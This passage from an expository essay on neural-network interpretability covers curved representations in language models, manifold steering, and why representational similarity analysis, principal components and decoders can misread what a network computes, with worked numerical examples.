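Two interventions tested whether Haiku uses the curve. Removing the six-dimensional subspace made the model much worse at predicting line breaks and had little effect on other tokens. For a finer test, they changed the count that the activations encode, from 42 to some other number $c$, by swapping averages:

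$$a_{\text{new}}=a-\mu_{42}+\mu_c.$$

Here $a$ is the activation and $\mu_c$ is the average activation for count $c$. Making this change in only the six dimensions changed whether Haiku predicted a line break.

The model also has to compare the count with the line's width, which lies on a curve of its own. Attention heads do the comparing. If the count and the width were single numbers, the product of a head's query and key would just grow with both, with no peak where the line is nearly full. Curves allow a better comparison. Suppose each character is worth 2 degrees on a circle of radius 1, so that a count of $i$ lies at $2i$ degrees and a width of $k$ at $2k$ degrees. If the head turns the counts forward by 16 degrees before taking the dot product, the result is

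$$\cos\big(2(k-i)-16\big)^\circ.$$

This reaches its maximum of 1 when 8 characters remain, whatever the width. With 38 remaining it is 0.5.

Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that align the vectors for count and width. In the residual stream, these vectors are only weakly aligned, with a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. Multiplying them by such a head's query and key weights aligns each count almost perfectly with a slightly larger width. A random head in the same layer showed almost no such structure.

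A single head would be imprecise. In the example, the result is still 0.96 with 0 or 16 characters remaining, so these cases are hard to distinguish from 8. Haiku's actual curves have more dimensions, which sharpen the peak, and the model uses several of these "boundary heads" with different offsets. One of them gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but the sum of three heads' outputs separates the two cases. After finding the first head, Gurnee and colleagues predicted that there would be others, because a single head's output was too nearly straight to form the curve they saw.

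Near the end of the network, the number of characters remaining on the line and the length of the next word vary in almost perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. With 8 characters remaining, for example, "tin" fits because it takes 4 characters, counting a space, while "aluminum" doesn't because it takes 9. On real text, a boundary found this way scored 0.91 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

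The account also led to a way of disrupting the model's predictions. Some of the counting heads attend to the previous line break, but in listings of code changes they attend instead to "@@", which marks the start of a section. Inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt, without changing the line's length, drew the heads' attention away from the previous line break, and Haiku failed to predict the next one. Most of 180 other character pairs had only a moderate effect.

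This case was unusually tractable because the researchers could compute the true count for any text, vary it at will, and check each step against the network's weights. They still made little progress when they started with probes, because they didn't know which quantities Haiku tracks until they examined the learned features. They didn't work out how the model infers one width from several uneven lines, or how it handles words made of several tokens. Even drawing the curve is much harder for concepts that nobody can place along a scale.

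### Steering along a curve

Steering means changing a model's activations as it runs in order to change its output. The usual method adds a fixed vector, often the average difference between the activations for two kinds of prompt, which moves the activations in a straight line. If the model represents a concept along a curve, this moves the activations off the curve.

Put the seven days on a circle of radius 1, each 51.4 degrees after the last.

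| Day | Angle | Coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0° | (1, 0) |
| Tuesday | 51.4° | (0.62, 0.78) |
| Wednesday | 102.9° | (−0.22, 0.97) |
| Thursday | 154.3° | (−0.90, 0.43) |

Monday and Thursday are almost opposite each other on the circle of days. The midpoint of the straight line between them is (0.05, 0.22), which is only 0.22 from the centre and not close to any day. The midpoint along the circle is (0.22, 0.97), between Tuesday and Wednesday. In general, the straight midpoint of two points separated by an angle $\phi$ is $\cos(\phi/2)$ from the centre. For neighbouring days this distance is 0.90, so the midpoint stays close to the circle. For January and July, which are exactly opposite on the circle of months, it is 0, and the midpoint is equally far from every month. The straight and circular paths end at the same point, so the choice between them matters only when steering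 part of the way.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared the two routes in Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a smooth closed curve through the average activations for the seven days in layer 28. As they steered along it from one day to another, the model's answers passed through the days in between. Along the straight line, the probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours. They also measured how far the output probabilities $p$ strayed from the nearest ones the model normally produces, $q$, using the distance

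$$-\log\sum_i\sqrt{p_i\,q_i}$$

added up along the path.

| Task | Along the curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

We'd expect part of this advantage because the curve runs through the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday, so the model should name those days on the way to Thursday. Wurgaft and colleagues ran a more persuasive test in reverse. Without using the fitted curve, they searched for activations that would make the outputs pass smoothly from day to day. For days, the paths they found lay closer to the curve than straight lines did, with an $R^2$ of 0.77 against 0.42.

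It is unclear whether points between the days on the circle mean anything. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" shifts the activation towards Sunday and "very late" towards Tuesday, as if the circle represented continuous time. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) reproduced such shifts with clock times, but they were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases like "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's estimate of a train's departure time by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large shift in a direction off the circle, taken from the actual difference between activations for early and late times, changed it by between one and two hours.

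When Gupta and colleagues steered around the circle in layer 2 instead of layer 28, the output changed in steps, staying nearly constant around each day and switching quickly in between. They argue that steering in a late layer looked smooth because activations there translate almost directly into word probabilities. In ordinary web text, the activations formed seven clusters with little between them, once the researchers removed the shift that each context applies equally to all seven days. When a prompt was ambiguous between two days, the activation moved towards the centre of the circle rather than around it.

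On this evidence, the model has seven states arranged in a ring, and the curve joining them comes from the fitting. The hole-counting test wouldn't have detected this, since seven separate points on a circle also produce a long-lasting hole. Days may be a special case because there are only seven. Gupta and colleagues also acknowledge that having a separate word for each day contributes substantially to the steps but doesn't fully explain them.

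For quantities that truly are continuous, following the curve can still help. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), a model's predictions initially followed a bell curve with a mean of 300. Steering in a straight line towards a mean of 700 made the predictions spread too widely by the time their mean reached 500, while steering along the manifold kept their shape. On artificial data, *Curveball Steering* (2026) found that straight and curved steering performed alike when the curvature was low, but straight steering failed badly when it was high. Earlier curved methods needed someone to label the points and say whether they form a cycle or a sequence, but *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that learns the geometry without either.

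*PersonaManifold* (2026) proposes dividing the distance along the manifold by the straight-line distance before choosing a curved path. On the circle of days, the ratio is 1.03 for Monday and Tuesday and 1.38 for Monday and Thursday, so a curved path is worth using only for the second pair.

Geometry can also help predict when an ordinary steering vector will fail. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested steering on 36 sets of questions about a chat model's behaviour and personality. Steering worked more reliably when the activation differences averaged to make the vector pointed in similar directions, and when the two kinds of example were well separated along it. On the circle of days, the direction of the step to the next day depends on the starting day. Going from Monday to Tuesday means adding (−0.38, 0.78), but going from Thursday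 to Friday means adding (0, −0.87). Averaged over all seven days, the differences cancel exactly, so the steering vector for "one day later" is zero.

However, low agreement doesn't prove that a concept is curved, because noisy examples or a mixture of several concepts would also lower it. Some failures are also unrelated to curvature. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), the most common kind of failure (30 to 90 per cent) occurred on prompts for which the model didn't seem to encode the concept. Another 10 to 27 per cent came from activations so unstable that small changes had large effects later in the network.

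### Curves from smooth data

Arithmetic does not explain GPT-2's unused circles. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces such circles to the text that models learn from. How often two months appear near each other depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. Karkada and colleagues prove that this symmetry alone produces circles in word embeddings, simple models that give each word a list of numbers based only on which words occur together.

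Four seasons are enough to see why. Let each season have a similarity of 1 with itself, 0.5 with its neighbours and 0.2 with the opposite season:

$$S=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5&0.2&0.5\\0.5&1&0.5&0.2\\0.2&0.5&1&0.5\\0.5&0.2&0.5&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The principal components are the lists of numbers that $S$ only rescales, and a larger scaling factor means more variance. (We can ignore the list of four equal numbers, because centring the data removes it.) Multiplying either (1, 0, −1, 0) or (0, 1, 0, −1) by $S$ gives 0.8 times the same list, while the remaining list, (1, −1, 1, −1), is scaled by 0.2. If we plot the first two against each other, winter is at (1, 0), spring at (0, 1), summer at (−1, 0) and autumn at (0, −1). The seasons form a circle in calendar order only because we assumed that neighbouring seasons are more alike than opposite ones.

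The months still formed a circle after Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that mentions two months together, because many other words also vary with the time of year. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the proof to other symmetries, including one that arranges musical chords in the circle of fifths. A network can thus inherit a neat geometry from its data whether or not that geometry is useful to the network. Smooth inputs have a similar effect. Even an untrained network turns a slowly changing picture into a smooth curve of activations, because nearly identical inputs give nearly identical activations.

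The plotting method can add structure of its own. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, warn neuroscientists that the simple patterns found by methods such as principal component analysis can mislead. Suppose thousands of units each drift up and down at random, independently of one another, over a long series of inputs. Nothing about this activity is organized, yet its principal components are smooth waves, and plotting the first two against each other gives a clean arch. The $i$th component's share of the variance is about

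$$\frac{6}{\pi^2 i^2},$$

which is 61 per cent for the first component and 91 per cent for the first six together.

Six components captured 95 per cent of the variance in Haiku's curve of character counts, not much more than they would for random drift. The curve's smooth shape and low dimension alone would therefore be weak evidence that Haiku uses it to count characters. Swapping one count for another along the curve changed where the model broke the line, which is better evidence.

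## Networks whose computation is known in advance

A method for reading brains or networks can be tested on a system that people already understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried standard neuroscience methods on the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in almost identical form, the Atari games console. Engineers had already photographed the chip and traced the connections among its 3,510 transistors, so Jonas and Kording could simulate it and record every transistor at once. They treated the first ten seconds of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as the chip's "behaviours".

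A processor reads an instruction from memory, such as one to add two stored numbers, carries it out and goes on to the next. A good account of the chip would describe its parts (an instruction decoder, an adder and small stores called registers) and how they work together, but none of the methods produced one.

To measure tuning, Jonas and Kording counted a spike each time a transistor switched from off to on. A few transistors were strongly tuned to the brightness of the last pixel displayed, but the five they examined are not directly involved in setting that brightness. The tuning probably reflects differences between stages of the game.

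For the lesion study, they jammed each transistor in the "on" position and checked whether each game still drew its first frame.

| Games that failed | Transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

The 186 transistors do small jobs, such as part of an addition, that one game happened to need and the other two didn't. Someone following the usual logic of a lesion study would call some of them "Donkey Kong transistors". Testing a fourth game would probably produce a different list.

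Analyses of overall activity gave true, false and unhelpful findings. Average activity in small regions of the chip had rhythms much like a brain's, but they were by-products of the computation. When Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all the transistors to six components, some followed the chip's clock and another followed its switching between reading and writing memory. Both signals are real, but they reveal little about how the chip processes information. A test of influence between regions correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, where results are held. When the chip ran the game Pitfall, the test missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

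One objection is that a chip is unlike a brain. In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski calls the comparison "provocative, but misleading", because brains have spare circuits, respond variably and rewire themselves as they learn. Michael Lewicki, who studies neural processing, told Communications of the ACM that the two cases aren't really comparable, though he agreed that more data won't be enough without theory. Jonas and Kording answer that many of the differences should make the chip easier to understand, because it has one kind of transistor, behaves the same way every time and allows any experiment.

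The point about spare circuits weakens the lesion result, since few single neurons in a large brain are as indispensable as those 1,560 transistors, but it doesn't explain the misleading tuning. The lesion test was also very coarse, because starting a game uses many parts of the chip at once. Jonas and Kording say they would have learned more from lesions if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. Han and colleagues came closer to that when they compared 86 + 15 with 86 + 16 in language models to find arithmetic units.

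Artificial networks are a better test case than a chip for methods that measure geometry because they learn, their activity is graded, and researchers can decide in advance what they will compute.

### The same outputs from different distances

The simplest useful case is a two-layer linear network, which has no nonlinear step. Its first layer turns an input $x$ into hidden activations $h=W_1x$, and its second turns those into the output $W_2h$. Take the weights

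$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}3&-1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

With suitable inputs, the hidden activations are those of the cat, dog and truck in the two-unit example. We now insert an invertible matrix $Q$ after the first layer and its inverse before the second:

$$Q=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad Q^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}0.25&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

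The new weights are

$$QW_1=\begin{pmatrix}4&4\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2Q^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}0.75&-2\\0&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

| Picture | Input | Hidden, before | Hidden, after | Output, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 3) | (4, 6) | (16, 3) | (6, 6) |
| dog | (−2, 3) | (1, 6) | (4, 3) | (−3, 6) |
| truck | (0, 1) | (1, 2) | (4, 1) | (1, 2) |

For the cat, for example, the new second layer computes 0.75 × 16 − 2 × 3 = 6 and 2 × 3 = 6, as before. The outputs agree for every possible input, because

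$$(W_2Q^{-1})(QW_1)x=W_2W_1x.$$

Before the change, the dog is at a distance of 3 from the cat and 4 from the truck. Afterwards it is 12 from the cat and 2 from the truck, and the distance from cat to truck has grown from 5 to 12.2. The two RDMs correlate at 0.01, so someone using RSA would conclude that the networks have nothing in common, although they compute exactly the same function.

Any invertible matrix other than a rotation or a reflection will change some of the distances.

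This particular $Q$ would also work in a network with ReLU units, because it only multiplies each unit by a positive number. Doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias doubles its activation, and halving its outgoing weights cancels the change.

Conversely, if we change $W_2$ but not $W_1$, the function changes while the hidden distances stay the same. In a related result about learning, *The Geometry of Updates* (Sweeney, 2026) proves that two tasks can evoke identical activations but require perpendicular changes to the output layer.

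### Four kinds of solution

The example shows that an RDM can mislead, but not how often. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out every way a two-layer linear network can reach the lowest possible training error. They divided these solutions into four types, according to what else the weights minimize. In the table, the columns of $X$ are the training inputs, and $\|\cdot\|^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix.

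| Type of solution | What it also minimizes | Possible hidden distances |
|---|---|---|
| General linear | Nothing | Many sets |
| Least-squares | $\|W_2W_1\|^2$ | Many sets |
| Minimum representation-norm | $\|W_1X\|^2+\|W_2\|^2$ | One set |
| Minimum weight-norm | $\|W_1\|^2+\|W_2\|^2$ | One set |

The first two types differ only in how they respond to inputs unlike any in the training data. A general linear solution can respond to these in any way, while a least-squares solution keeps the overall mapping from input to output as small as possible. On the training data, the hidden layer of either type can carry information that the task doesn't need, as long as the second layer discards it or cancels it out. Braun and colleagues used this freedom to arrange the hidden patterns for a set of items in the shape of an elephant without changing the network's answers.

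A minimum representation-norm solution minimizes the total size of the hidden activations and the second layer's weights, while a minimum weight-norm solution minimizes the total size of both layers' weights. Neither solution contains anything superfluous, since that would add to the total. Two solutions of the same kind can therefore differ only by a rotation or reflection of the hidden patterns, which doesn't affect the RDM.

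We can calculate both sets of distances for the function in the example.

| Network | Cat–dog | Cat–truck | Dog–truck | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 5 | 4 | 17 |
| With $Q$ inserted | 12 | 12.2 | 2 | 41.6 |
| Minimum representation-norm | 3.5 | 2.2 | 2.3 | varies with the inputs' scale |
| Minimum weight-norm | 5.1 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 10.2 |

All four networks give identical outputs. A network trained to do this task with the smallest possible weights will have the distances in the last row, however many hidden units it has beyond two.

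The type of solution affects whether RSA can track function. Braun and colleagues let networks drift randomly among solutions of one type without changing the function they computed. With least-squares solutions, the correlation between two networks' RDMs rose and fell unpredictably, whether the networks computed the same function or different ones. With the two more constrained types, the correlation stayed constant. But those two types differ in geometry, so RSA can still give an imperfect score for two networks that compute the same function.

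Linear predictivity would give a perfect score to the original network and the one with $Q$ inserted, since each unit in one hidden layer is a weighted sum of units in the other. In larger networks, Braun and colleagues found that the score depended more on the types of solution than on whether the networks computed the same function. A hidden layer with a lot of information the task doesn't need can accurately predict one with little of it, even if the two networks compute different functions. Prediction in the opposite direction is poor even when they compute the same function.

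### Noise that fixes the geometry

If so many geometries are possible, we need to explain why different people, and different trained networks, often end up with similar ones. Braun and colleagues tested whether some geometries work better than others when a system is noisy or is given new data.

Good performance on new inputs can't select a geometry, because it depends only on the product $W_2W_1$. Noise in the input can't do so either, for the same reason. Noise in the weights can. Take the smallest possible network, with one input $x$, one hidden unit and one output $w_2w_1x$, and add independent noise $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ to the two weights. The output is then wrong by

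$$w_2\xi_1x+w_1\xi_2x+\xi_1\xi_2x,$$

and if each noise term has a variance of $\sigma^2$, the average squared error is

$$\sigma^2x^2\,(w_1^2+w_2^2+\sigma^2).$$

Suppose the task needs $w_2w_1=4$. Weights of 1 and 4 make $w_1^2+w_2^2$ equal to 17, while weights of 2 and 2 make it 8, so when the weights have a small amount of noise, the balanced network has less than half the squared error. Both networks multiply noise in the input by 4.

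For a whole layer, Braun and colleagues prove that the networks with the least error under weight noise are exactly the minimum representation-norm solutions, provided the noise in the two layers has a suitable relative size. Unreliable weights therefore favour a single geometry.

This may help explain why Petre and colleagues found similar geometries in different people, since the strength of real synapses fluctuates. In artificial networks, training often favours small weights, through an explicit penalty or because the weights start small. Braun and colleagues call this an inductive bias rather than a general principle. Nobody has shown that synaptic noise causes the similar geometries in people, which could also come from similar bodies, senses and experiences.

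The proofs cover only linear networks, so Braun and colleagues also trained networks of 1,024 ReLU units to recognize handwritten digits. They could reshape the hidden activations for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing the predicted label of any training image. They then altered trained networks in ways that exactly preserve the output, by duplicating units, rescaling them, or adding units with outgoing weights of zero. Noise in the weights harmed all three kinds of altered network more than the originals. The units added with zero weights begin to affect the output once noise makes those weights nonzero. Noise harmed the networks with duplicated units least, because the noise in the copies partly averages out.

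### Easy features take up most of the variance

An ordinarily trained network can have a misleading geometry even if nobody has deliberately rearranged it. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to report two features of a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one entry, and the hard feature was whether four other entries contained an odd number of ones. The second is much harder to learn because flipping any one of the four entries changes the answer. The two features were independent of each other, and the networks learned to report both perfectly on new lists.

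The easy and hard features had equal roles in the output, but *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the easy feature explained over 50 per cent of the variance in the last hidden layer's activity and the hard one about 5 per cent.

A layer with two units is enough to show the effect on geometry. Suppose unit 1 is 3 or −3 depending on the easy feature, and unit 2 is 1 or −1 depending on the hard one. A later unit can read either feature perfectly from the sign of the corresponding unit. But inputs that differ only in the easy feature are 6 apart, while inputs that differ only in the hard feature are 2 apart. The first principal component is the easy feature, and it accounts for 90 per cent of the variance.

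RSA is even more biased toward the easy feature. Across the four possible inputs, this layer's RDM correlates at 0.998 with the RDM of a network that computes only the easy feature, and at −0.44 with that of a network that computes only the hard one. Under RSA, the real networks that computed both features also looked very similar to those trained on the easy feature alone and very different from those trained on the hard feature alone. Some networks trained on hard features even looked more like networks trained on easy features than like other networks trained on the same task.

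Principal component analysis also missed the hard feature. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the top two components of a network's activity, its accuracy was still perfect on the easy feature but no better than chance on the hard one. Accuracy on the hard feature rose above chance only when they kept at least four components. Adding more easy features to the task pushed the hard one into even later components. A t-SNE plot worked better with one easy feature but also failed when there were enough of them.

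The hard feature was important despite its small share of the variance. By steering the networks, Lampinen and colleagues could reverse every report of one feature without affecting the other, and the hard feature required a smaller intervention.

Part of the imbalance comes from the order of learning. Networks learn easy features first, and the easy feature's share of the variance kept growing long after the network had learned it. Training on the hard feature first reduced the imbalance but did not eliminate it. The rest seems to come from there being many ways to compute a hard feature. A network can compute "exactly one of A and B" as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", and these leave different intermediate results in the layer. When Lampinen and colleagues counted all the activity related to the hard feature's four entries, and also trained on that feature first,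 the imbalance disappeared.

Other properties that shouldn't matter also affected how much variance a feature took up. Features that were rare in the training data took up less than common ones, and in transformers, features that the network had to output later took up less than those it output earlier. The bias towards easy features isn't universal. In one experiment, convolutional networks with shortcut connections between layers represented an object's shape more strongly than its colour, although colour was easier to learn. One combination of training settings also produced a slight bias towards hard features.

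These results complicate the comparison of networks with brains. Very different networks predict brain activity about equally well, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest this could be because they all share the simplest features, which dominate the variance. Such a bias would also make reaching the noise ceiling weaker evidence that a model matches the brain. If two people represent a hard feature in incompatible ways, neither brain's activity predicts that part of the other's, so a model can reach the ceiling without computing the feature. It is not known whether brains have this bias toward simple features.

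Sparse autoencoders might also miss hard features, because their training rewards them for reconstructing variance. Suppose an autoencoder can represent an activation of size $a$ with a feature of size $f$, and its loss is

$$(a-f)^2+\lambda f,$$

where the second term is the penalty that keeps features sparse. The best choice is $f=a-\lambda/2$, or zero if that would be negative. With $\lambda=2$, an easy feature of size 3 comes out at 2, while a hard feature of size 1 disappears. A smaller penalty would keep both, at the price of more active features. Lampinen and colleagues make the general argument from the loss but did not train autoencoders to test it.

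Interventions don't fully solve the problem, because researchers usually use the same methods to choose what to intervene on. Steering along the first principal component would confirm that the network uses the easy feature but would not reveal that another feature exists. Lampinen and colleagues recommend a fuller description of the system's behaviour. In their small networks, listing all the outputs would show that the strongest components leave one unexplained. A language model does too many things for such a list to be complete.

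### Computing with encrypted numbers

A more extreme case is homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Suppose a clerk has to add 3 and 4 on a clock numbered from 0 to 9, without learning what the two numbers are. We move the 3 forward by a secret 7, which gives 0, and the 4 forward by a secret 8, which gives 2. The clerk adds 0 and 2 and hands back 2. We then move that back by 15, the total of the two secrets, and get 7, the sum of 3 and 4.

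If we choose new secrets at random each time, the numbers the clerk sees are unrelated to the true ones. An RDM of those numbers would have no useful structure, and no decoder could recover the 3 or the 4 without the secrets. This toy scheme can only add, but fully homomorphic encryption can do any algebraic calculation in a similar way.

Lampinen and colleagues use homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data, to show that a system can compute methodically with information that no simple decoder could find. Failing to decode information from a system therefore doesn't prove that the system isn't using it. They aren't suggesting that brains or trained networks encrypt anything. Homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, which they take as a hint that efficiency pushes learning systems towards more readable formats. The example is therefore weak evidence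 about any real network.

### Solutions that ordinary training misses

When many separately trained networks arrive at the same geometry, it is tempting to conclude that the task requires it. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, tested this with recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another and so can hold information over time. They used three tasks that neuroscientists often study:

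- adding up one of two noisy signals while ignoring the other, with a cue to say which
- remembering whether the last pulse on each of three channels was up or down
- remembering an angle during a delay and then reporting it

For each task they trained 40 ordinary networks, using ten random seeds at each of four scales of initial weights. These networks learned the solutions that earlier studies had reported. For example, they stored a remembered angle as a fixed point on a ring of stable states, as in the ring model of head direction.

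Qian and Pehlevan then trained a new network with an extra penalty for resembling an ordinary one:

$$L'=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda S.$$

Here $S$ measures how well the new network's activity linearly predicts the ordinary network's. They left out the part of the activity that drives the output, which the two networks must share if both do the task. They couldn't use RSA for the penalty, because a network could lower its RSA score almost to zero by keeping a copy of the ordinary solution and adding a lot of irrelevant activity.

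The new networks also learned the tasks, but using oscillations instead of stable states. In the angle task, the activity rotated throughout the delay, and the direction that encoded the angle rotated with it. A researcher who had seen only the 40 ordinary networks might have concluded that remembering an angle requires a ring of stable states.

The alternatives usually performed somewhat worse under the conditions used in training, so the ordinary solutions may be common partly because they work well. But one alternative did better at adding up a signal when noise was high, and another did better at remembering angles when both the noise and the delay were large. In the signal-adding task, recordings from animals look more like the ordinary solution. Qian and Pehlevan argue that unrealistic alternatives are still useful for finding out when and why brains use the simple solutions.

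### What a simple reader can extract

The best defence of representational geometry is that activity has to be read by something. If the next brain area or layer is a simple reader, such as a weighted sum followed by a threshold, then the distances limit what it can extract. Suppose every hidden unit has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. For two equally common patterns a distance $d$ apart, even the best possible reader will confuse them with probability

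$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{2\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. In the original network in the example, the dog and the truck are 4 apart, so with $\sigma=1$ a reader mistakes one for the other 2.3 per cent of the time. With $Q$ inserted they are 2 apart, and the rate rises to 16 per cent. The two networks compute the same function only as long as their hidden units are free of noise.

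This part of the defence depends on where the noise comes from. If it enters with the input, $Q$ transforms the noise along with the signal. With $\Sigma$ as the covariance of the noise in the hidden layer and $\Delta$ as the difference between two hidden patterns, the squared Mahalanobis distance stays the same:

$$(Q\Delta)^\top(Q\Sigma Q^\top)^{-1}(Q\Delta)=\Delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\Delta.$$

The reader then makes exactly as many mistakes as before. Neurons are noisy at every stage, so distances probably matter in a brain. An ordinary artificial network has almost no noise in its hidden units after training, so a later layer can read even a very small difference.

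The geometry of a network's representations also affects what a classifier trained on them learns. Lampinen and colleagues took networks that had learned an easy and a hard feature, and trained classifiers on their hidden activations to predict a label that was equally related to both features. They then tested the classifiers on inputs where the two features pointed to different answers. When both features had been good predictors in training, linear and nonlinear classifiers alike relied mostly on the easy one. So the large share of variance that an easy feature takes up can affect what a system learns later, even if it has no effect on the system's current behavior.

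The defence is weaker for an existing reader, because its weights have developed together with the layer it reads. In the example, the second layer of the altered network exactly compensates for $Q$. Braun and colleagues fitted a linear decoder to a hidden layer and then let the network drift among equivalent solutions. The decoder soon failed, but the network's own output stayed correct because its second layer had changed too. An outside decoder's failure is therefore poor evidence that the network has lost the information.

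The part of a network that reads a representation isn't always simple, either. In one of Qian and Pehlevan's alternative networks, a linear decoder could not reliably tell which of the two signals the network was supposed to accumulate, but a nonlinear decoder could. The network needed that information to do the task. Researchers don't have to assume how an artificial network reads a representation, because they can inspect the later layers' weights and change the activations those layers receive.
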